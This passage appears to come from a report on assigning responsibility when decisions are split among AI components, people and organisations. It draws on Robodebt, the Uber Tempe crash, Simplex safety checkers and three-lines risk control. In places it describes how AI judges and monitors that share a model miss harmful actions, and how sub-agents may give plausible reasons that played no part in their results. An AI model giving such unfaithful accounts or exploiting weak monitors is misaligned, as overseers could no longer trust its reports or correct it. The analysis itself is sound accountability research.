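A model's name is not enough to identify its version. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports tests of leading language models on rules with exceptions. Several results could not be reproduced six weeks later with the same prompt and test software, and the paper warns that performance can shift even under a single model name. If the bank records only the name, an engineer might rerun a case that was wrongly refused, get the right answer and mistakenly conclude that the interpreter was never at fault.

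Inputs need particular care because they are easy to leave out of a trace. In the TraceElephant tests, removing them lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19%, while removing information about the system's configuration and design lowered it to 23%. The trace should also preserve how the system labelled each input. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which a model was far more likely to flag a false claim as an error when the same text appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than from the model's own reasoning.

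The trace will lack anything the bank's suppliers don't disclose, such as a classifier's score, unless the bank negotiates for it. The bank also needs to decide how long to keep its records, since they may serve as evidence in court.

### From a faulty component to a responsible person

A perfect trace might prove that the interpreter's misreading caused the refusal, but it would not show who could have foreseen and prevented the misreading.

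Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected their action to have, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

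The calculation of blame can use either what the person believed or what they should have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers patients with high blood pressure has no blame relative to the doctor's beliefs. But the degree of blame relative to what the doctor should have known is high if the danger is well documented and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition.

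The same distinction applies to people who configure AI systems. Suppose a manager at the bank switches off a filter that would have caught every harmful action missed by two AI judges. The manager assumes that the judges err independently, as in the calculation for Yang's test, and expects 1.1% of harmful actions to get past both. On that expectation, the manager's degree of blame for a harmful action that gets through is 0.011. But in Yang's test 5.2% got past both judges, and if the manager should have run a similar test first, the degree of blame is 0.052. The trace would be the same in either case, so to choose between the figures an investigator needs to know what tests were available and whether checking them was part of the manager's job.

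Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that these measures leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Someone may foresee a fault but have no power to prevent it. For example, an engineer may warn that the interpreter confuses similar amounts, but the manager may refuse to delay the launch. The engineer then knows about the fault but can't delay the launch, while the manager, once warned, has both the knowledge and the authority to delay it.

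Suppose the outside provider updates the interpreting model on a Monday, and the new version starts misreading amounts. The trace shows that the errors began with the update. The provider's test results would show whether its staff could have foreseen them. The bank's change records would show whether the digital team had chosen to accept updates automatically, and who approved that. If the fault was so unusual that no reasonable test would have caught it, perhaps no individual is responsible for Monday's refusals.

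Responsibility could change during the week even if the component and its error stay the same. If customers complain on Tuesday and the head of the digital team reads the complaints but leaves the new version running until Friday, Wednesday's refusals, unlike Monday's, have a responsible person, because the head knew about the fault and could have stopped it.

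## What organisations show about divided decisions

Governments and companies divided decisions among people long before engineers divided them among software components. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) argues that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the results. At the bank, for instance, no single team's contribution seems bad enough to explain the refusal.

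### Blaming the leader or the whole group

When a divided decision goes wrong, people usually blame either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

Thompson (2014) writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. If the bank's chief executive apologised for the refusal, the teams might never have to explain why no component requested the employer's letter.

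Blaming only the organisation either treats all its members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all. An engineer who warned about the missing step would be in the same position as the manager who ignored the warning. Individuals also end up bearing many of the consequences and carrying out the reforms, whatever they did. Thompson still thinks courts and regulators should be able to fine organisations and make them pay compensation, but he objects to blaming only the organisation.

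He prefers to ask about each person. Someone is responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines three excuses that officials commonly offer:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Everyone involved could say the same, so an excuse that worked for one person would work for all of them.
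- "I didn't know." An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a drilling crew has strong incentives to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice." This usually means that the official did not choose the options. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they could have insisted that oil companies spend more on safety.

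The harm may be far greater than anything the individuals did wrong, even after an investigator has rejected every bad excuse. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation is set up and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear who must answer for it, even when many people contributed to the failure. He admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

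Investigators still need to find out who did what, or they can't tell which jobs to redesign. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission complained in its report that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it.

### Hierarchy, reporting and audit

Organisations have three long-established ways of controlling people who decide on their behalf, and each depends on someone doing a demanding job well.

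In a hierarchy, staff pass unusual cases upwards and a superior signs off on decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes both practices in Dutch public agencies. A signature is useful only if the superior has time to read the case and is willing to refuse; otherwise it mainly determines who gets the blame.

Delegation with a duty to report saves managers from reading every case. The subordinate decides, then explains what they did and what went wrong. This requires subordinates to report bad news, including their own mistakes, and managers to ask questions and act on the answers. A manager who receives a report can no longer plead ignorance, which gives some managers a reason to discourage reports. Thompson does not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but an investigator has to prove that it was deliberate.

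In an audit, someone outside the chain of command checks decisions. In Dutch municipalities, legal staff used to review welfare workers' decisions before they took effect, and citizens could later object to the agency or appeal to a court. Thompson thinks overseers need both independence and knowledge, and that these can conflict. The most useful knowledge often comes from colleagues who have become friends over many years, which makes them harder to criticise.

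### From front-line officials to system designers

These controls were designed for officials who decided one case at a time. Bovens and Zouridis followed two Dutch agencies as computers took over that work.

Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student who had arrived by car. The officials began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the officials' discretion shrank. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, although they were still formally responsible for it. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

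Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, cameras recorded most speeding offences and a computer issued fixed fines. If a road sign had been missing, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who design such systems. System designers, legal staff and IT experts decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect, and each choice applies to everyone. The grant system's designers built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. At the bank, the engineer who decided that any single document counts as "suitable supporting evidence" has the same kind of power.

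The change had benefits. A computer's decision does not depend on an official seeing whether someone came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems fully supported them, while most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much. Partial automation may therefore be worse than full automation or none, which is a warning for a bank whose employees approve an AI system's proposals.

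Bovens and Zouridis's account covers only large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Their account also fits language models imperfectly. The bank's policy engine resembles the Dutch computers because someone wrote its rules beforehand, whereas the bank's interpreter judges each message separately, as a front-line official would, and can make choices that no designer anticipated. Designers still choose the model and its instructions, but they have less control over each reading than over a written rule.

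### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one simple calculation across the country, so it should have been easy to establish who was responsible for it. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government compared people's reported income with tax office data and relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over time.

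Averaging income can make someone appear to owe a debt they don't owe. Suppose someone earns nothing and claims benefits for half a year, then works for the other half, earning A$2,000 a fortnight. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, although they correctly reported earning nothing.

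By late 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims the next year. A royal commission then investigated how it had happened. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

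Many people were involved in the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The commissioner writes in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that there was little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings. The preface also refers to "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

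The duty to report failed. The commission found that a department lawyer took no steps to advise executives on the extent of the legal risk because "she knew that such advice was unwanted by them" (InQueensland, 2023). It also found that some actions by Renée Leon, a former head of the department, in an important test case were designed to avoid scrutiny of the scheme.

However, Leon had testified that the minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme, the Goulburn Post reports. The commission found that Robert publicly cited statistics about the accuracy of debts that he knew could not be right. Robert responded that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down. Disputes like this are common when many people are involved, because each person can point to something that someone else did or failed to do.

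Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. The commission looked at a tribunal that reviews government decisions, the national ombudsman and the regulator for privacy and information, all of which might have halted it but "did not or could not". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

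Robodebt supports part of Bovens and Zouridis's account. Officials made the decisive choice to treat an average as evidence of a debt, and the system then applied it to everyone. But Bovens and Zouridis place most of the discretion with designers and legal and technical staff, whereas the commission criticised department heads and ministers. They also thought that computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but the Robodebt system consistently applied an unlawful rule.

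Putting the policy judgement in one place therefore did not make anyone answer for it. Averaging is easy to understand, so lack of explainability was not the main obstacle. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that the scheme was not technically an AI system. The missing explanation was legal, and people who could have asked for it had reasons not to. One advantage of concentrating the judgement was that the government could stop new debts of this kind with a single decision.

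The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several resemble proposals Bovens and Zouridis made two decades earlier, such as opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Others would make it harder to avoid bad news. Proposals for new policies would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Officials would have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not. The commission also wanted the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former agency heads, so that leaving the job would not end their accountability.

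### Engineers who see one module

Some Robodebt officials seem to have avoided information they could have obtained, but engineers who build one part of a larger AI system may never come across such information. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI about the harms their systems might cause. Most acknowledged that harm was possible but thought preventing it was someone else's job.

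Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer can use a module without knowing how it works inside, and its maker doesn't need to know what others will use it for. This speeds up development, but it also encourages engineers to treat other people's work, and the people it affects, as outside their concern.

The interviewees gave different reasons depending on where they worked:

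- A researcher who had developed a general method for optimising models saw no special risk in it, because any machine learning could be abused. Another compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels.
- An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts knew that the output might be biased. He expected the next engineer to deal with it and placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service.
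- A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was close to the people who used them. But programme managers dealt with those clients, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

These answers combine three separate claims. Some interviewees thought they had no power over later uses, some lacked the knowledge to judge them, and some said it wasn't their role. A student building software to detect cancer, for instance, did not know enough about the X-ray machine to understand the limits of the data. More training might help the student, but it would do little for one engineer who had no working hours set aside for responsible AI.

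Checklists did not solve the problem, partly because filling them in had low status. Some teams gave the work to contractors, who knew less about the system. Widder and Nafus argue that many guidelines wrongly assume that individual engineers can see and control the whole system.

They propose "located accountability" instead, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Each person starts from what they can see and do in their own position, and builds working relationships with the people before and after them in the chain. Engineers do not have to predict every use of their work. At the bank, the engineer who designs the interpreter's record could not be expected to predict every hardship, but could ask contact-centre staff which facts customers keep mentioning, and would probably hear about job losses within a day.

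Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put this into practice. Companies could keep the modules and have each developer record known flaws in a document that accompanies the model. They could strengthen the connections between modules, for example with contracts that require suppliers to answer customers' questions about training data. Or they could give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. Their example of the third is a patient intake form for a vaccination project in North Carolina. The form's developers met community health workers every week for 19 months. The bank could manage the first two fairly easily, but few companies would accept the third for every product.

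Some interviewees did act beyond their modules. One team removed parts of a tool that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. On another team, an engineer watched footage for a project to track garment workers and saw 15-hour working days. The team then put off the project until the client withdrew. The engineer could object because she had seen the data, which a stricter division of labour might have given to someone else.

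The sample supports conclusions about how such reasoning works, but not about how common it is. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals. The group covered four continents and included company employees, university researchers and open-source contributors, but only one woman. The study had no comparison group of engineers who build whole products, so it can't separate the effects of modularity from those of profit, deadlines and management. It also recorded what participants said about their responsibility, but didn't measure whether their systems caused harm.

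### Agents that direct other agents

In some AI systems, an orchestrating model splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. This resembles a manager with a team, so the bank might be tempted to govern it as it would a human team.

Suppose the bank's orchestrator asks a sub-agent to check a customer's documents, and the sub-agent replies "insufficient". A human manager could ask the employee which document was missing, compare the answer with the file and discipline an employee who had not looked. The orchestrator can also ask, but only if the sub-agent still has the relevant information, and the answer may be a plausible reason that played no part in the result. The orchestrator could also reject the work or use a different sub-agent. That might correct this case, but unlike the threat of dismissal, it does not affect how the work is done beforehand.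 The nearest equivalent to that threat is training, which the model's provider usually controls.

The orchestrator also sees a smaller share of the work as delegation gets deeper. If it directs five sub-agents and each of those directs five more, 30 agents work below it. If every agent returns one summary to the agent above, the orchestrator receives five of the 30 summaries, and an employee who reads only the final answer sees none.

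*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that delegation of this kind fragments decisions, evidence and responsibility, especially when it crosses from one company's software to another's. The paper lists six kinds of information an investigator would need about a decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. A rule engine supplies five of the six by design, while a system of agents supplies none of them reliably.

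The contrast is plausible, but it comes from Solozobov's own analysis and not from tests on working systems. The paper's claim about the effect of deeper delegation is also an expectation for others to test. Agents may still leave useful evidence when the score is zero. In the TraceElephant benchmark, researchers had full inputs and could rerun parts of multi-agent systems, whereas a manager can't rerun a meeting. An organisation that runs all its own agents could in principle keep a better record of their work than it has of its employees' work.

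A good record still doesn't make anyone answerable. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls an AI-shaped decision or evaluation an "unowned judgment" when no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. One of Ye's examples is an academic reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper without being able to defend them. A trace could show that the model wrote the objections, but not whether the reviewer had understood and adopted them. Similarly, Solozobov points out that a human override can look the same in a log whether the person examined the case or just clicked a button.

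Ye proposes checkpoints for important judgements, where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take charge of any correction. The proposal comes from a short position paper about people who work with AI, which does not test the checkpoints or discuss agents that direct other agents. The idea applies to the bank if it puts a checkpoint where a person still has a real choice. An employee could decide which requests the orchestrator may refuse without review and which tasks its sub-agents may delegate further. Asking the same employee to endorse the work of 31 agents from a one-line summary would make them an owner in name only.

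### Three lines of risk control

Banks already commonly divide oversight among people using a scheme known as the three lines. The business owner takes and manages a risk, a separate risk function sets standards and challenges the owner, and internal audit checks whether both have done their jobs. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues proposed using this scheme for systems of many AI components, and the table applies it to the bank's assistant.

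| Line | Work on the assistant | What makes the work difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Decides what the assistant may do, watches refusals and complaints across the whole system, and fixes faults | Knows the system best, but may have targets for cost and speed |
| Risk function | Sets requirements for testing, challenges the owner's evidence, and can delay a launch or take the matter to senior managers | Depends on the owner for much of its information |
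| Internal audit | Samples decisions, checks the records and the work of the other two lines, and reports to the board | Has the most independence, but often arrives late and may lack technical knowledge |

The lines split Thompson's two requirements between different people, since those in the first line know the most and those in the third are the most independent. The scheme also shows two faults in the bank's original arrangement. Nobody in the first line owned the deferral decision as a whole. The compliance team, which would normally challenge other people's choices, had chosen the guard's settings itself, so it would be checking its own work if it reviewed them.

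The bank could correct this by making one manager the owner of the whole decision, including anything that belongs to no single component. That manager would approve the guard's settings, and compliance staff would challenge them. Thresholds need an owner too. In an example from Solozobov, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The fault could lie in the score, the threshold or how the two interact, but a team that owns only the model has little reason to look beyond the score.

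AI can help with the work of each line, but a person in that line still has to answer for it. Sharing a model can also make the lines less independent. If the risk function checks the assistant with the same rented model, both may miss the same cases, as the AI judges in Yang's test often did. The organisation chart would not show this problem, because the teams would still be separate.

Three lines can also spread responsibility further, with each assuming that another has checked. Robodebt had government lawyers and several outside bodies that could review decisions or investigate, yet unlawful debts continued for years. The royal commission therefore recommended that department heads be legally required to ensure their staff help with the Ombudsman's investigations. The bank's auditors need something similar, such as access to execution traces without having to ask the team they are auditing.

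That access usually does not extend beyond the company. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" when describing how little the organisations in a supply chain can see of one another's work. When the bank's orchestrator delegates a task to another firm's agent, the bank's auditors can inspect what that agent did only if the contract gives them the right.

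## What control engineering shows about layered authority

Engineers who build aircraft, robots and self-driving cars decide in advance which components may overrule others. Their choice determines which parts need proof of safety and affects how much an investigator can explain after an accident.

### Who may overrule whom

In a hierarchical controller, upper layers set goals and lower layers carry them out. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a flight guidance system that sends steering commands to an autopilot. The autopilot meets Level A of an aviation software standard, the strictest level, but the guidance system is so complex that engineers can certify it only to Level C. The combined system still has to meet Level A, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the autopilot, because the aircraft must stay safe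 even when the guidance system sends a bad command. After an incident, an investigator with a record of the commands can tell whether the guidance system set a bad goal or the autopilot carried out a good one badly.

Robot builders of the early 1980s mostly divided control into sensing, planning and execution, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998). *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided it by behaviour instead. The robot's lowest layer avoids objects, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. A higher layer can read and replace the data inside a lower one, which suppresses the lower layer's normal behaviour. The lower layer keeps running and has no information about the layer above. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

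In this kind of layered robot, no component holds the whole plan. Each layer consists of small processors that exchange messages, with no shared memory or central control, and messages often get lost. An investigator who asks why the robot turned left may find hundreds of messages but no decision to turn left. However, the lower layers form a complete working system on their own, so the investigator can switch off the upper layers and see whether the robot still turns.

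Brooks debugged the lowest layer thoroughly and then never changed it. If a higher layer fails to respond in time, the robot still avoids obstacles. This makes the robot robust, but it doesn't prove that the robot will never hit anything, because a higher layer might suppress obstacle avoidance at the wrong moment. Proving that would require examining every layer that can interfere with it.

The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, gives final authority to the simpler of two controllers. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple, verified one takes over if a command might push the machine beyond its safety limits. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight software and a secondary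 controller that uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

After an incident, an investigator can use a Simplex log to find when the system switched to the simple controller and which limit triggered the switch. The investigator may not be able to tell from the log why the complex controller issued the dangerous command, but does not need to know that to check whether the safety mechanism worked. The case for the system's safety depends on evidence about the simple controller and the switching rule.

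### A simple checker beside a complex component

Sha explains the argument for this arrangement with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts lists correctly but can't prove the same for a fast one. They run the fast program first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even though nobody has verified the fast program.

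Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha's method checks only whether the machine could recover afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. When the machine is in state x and the complex controller proposes command u, the switch predicts the next state, f(x, u). If f(x, u) is in R, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller acts. If the machine starts in R, and the simple controller always keeps it there, the machine never leaves R, whatever the complex controller proposes.

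For a car, the simple controller might just brake in a straight line at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over once a stationary obstacle ahead is within about 31 metres. Until then, the complex controller can choose the speed and steering, as long as the switch recalculates the takeover distance as the speed changes.

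Engineers can concentrate their testing and proofs on this small part of the system. Sha says they need to show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have planned for. They can then replace the complex controller as often as they like without repeating the proof. In slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo adds that a simple, reliable core matters more than many different components, because spreading effort over several versions can reduce reliability.

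The proof for the sorting system holds no matter which program replaces the fast one, and Sha points out that it holds even if a person does. It would also hold for a neural network, which engineers can't verify line by line. A policy engine that can block a language model's actions relies on the same reasoning.

### Limits, sensors and false alarms

A checker guarantees only what its limits specify. If it tested a sorting program only for correct order, it would accept a program that deleted every item, because an empty list counts as sorted. Sha's checker catches this because its designers also forbade deletions. The braking rule for the car is similarly incomplete. It prevents the car from hitting a stationary object ahead, but not from being hit from behind when it stops suddenly.

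The guarantee also depends on accurate information about the world. If the checker and the complex controller use the same list of obstacles, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from it. This is the main difficulty with applying the argument to learned components. A simple checker can oversee a neural network that generates steering commands. But if the checker gets pedestrians' positions from another network, someone has to show that this second network is reliable, which brings back most of the original problem.

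Separate sensors and software reduce the risk of a shared fault. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. But two independent systems may interfere with each other, and engineers need a rule for what happens when their outputs conflict.

False alarms create pressure to weaken a checker. A car that brakes hard for shadows is unpleasant and may be dangerous, so its engineers have a good reason to delay braking until the hazard is more certain. Uber's engineers added a one-second delay.

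### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

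| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between unknown object and vehicle | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
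| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. The software could assign goals to pedestrians, but its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk. They omitted this even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

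When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. At the hardest braking the software allowed, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies like this, so that the software could confirm the hazard or the operator could take over. Vasquez received no alert when the pause began. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

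The board could follow all this because the software classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate steps, and recorded the results. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking might have left no classifications to examine. It might also have avoided this fault, which occurred because a new label from the classification step erased the history that the prediction step needed. Designers can train a single network to report what it detects, but those reports may not be faithful.

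### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It resembled a simple checker in some respects, since it was separate from Uber's software and had its own sensors. But the car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave the board two reasons why Uber disabled one of the systems. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Disabling one system avoided the conflict, but the engineers had not settled which system could overrule the other.

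Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

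Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequencies and worked out a priority rule with Volvo, so the two systems could run together. It had also removed the one-second pause and stopped discarding an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash.

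### The operator and the company

With the factory system off and Uber's own braking restricted, safety depended on Vasquez. The board found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

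The board also described her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Research in aviation and industry has repeatedly found that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber was therefore relying on her to do something people do badly, and improving its software could have made her less likely to do it well.

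Uber had made the operator's task harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's managers could therefore have foreseen this kind of distraction, though not that it would happen on this particular night.

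Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The board attributed the weak supervision and poor risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture.

### What the board found and whom the state prosecuted

The board and the prosecutors agreed about Vasquez. The board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The board doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases.

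Eight months before the board published this analysis, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before and had passed the case to a neighbouring county attorney, Sheila Polk. She gave no reasons for her finding in her one-page letter. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

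Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. This wasn't quite accurate, because Uber had also given her the second operator's recording duties. But those duties don't explain her inattention, since she hadn't used the car's tablet for 19 minutes. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages and the show was playing on another phone. They also argued that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

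*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez to respond instantly. According to the board's findings, she would have had several seconds to respond if she had been watching. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to keep watching for hours while the car drove itself.

### The moral crumple zone

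A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. The paper opens with the Tempe crash but develops the idea from earlier accidents.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The automated system had the right information and had used it to shut down the reactor. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set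 off the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, and many people kept blaming the operators even after expert reports gave a fuller account.

Vasquez fits the description less well than those operators do. She had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she broke a rule she knew, so it is hard to argue that she deserved no blame. The idea better describes what happened to everyone else's share of the blame. Other people removed the second operator, left the factory braking off and seldom checked the video, and none of them faced charges. Her guilt does not show that they were innocent, and a court that hears only her case has no reason to decide whether they were.

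In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) propose recording responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Their method links each person or organisation, including engineers during development, to specific tasks, decisions and resources, and they apply it retrospectively to the Tempe crash. They argue that such a record would help prevent the nearest operator from taking all the blame and would protect engineers who had worked carefully. Uber might have seen from such a record that its braking design assumed an alert operator, but that nobody was responsible for making sure the operator was alert.

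### Accidents as failures of control

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that in a growing share of accidents, every component works as designed and the harm comes from how the components interact. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for the component that failed and tried to make it more reliable or add a backup, which she says misses these accidents. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, but they misunderstood what the wider system needed.

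Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A safe system has to stay within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers, which may be people or programs, enforce these constraints. Each controller has a model of the current situation and updates it from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls are too weak to enforce the constraints, for instance because a controller's model is wrong. Leveson applies this to managers and regulators as well as machines, so by this account the Tempe crash involved several controllers.

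| Controller | What it could control | Weakness in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Speed and steering | Discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when her classification changed |
| Vasquez | The car, by taking over | Was not watching the road, and got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
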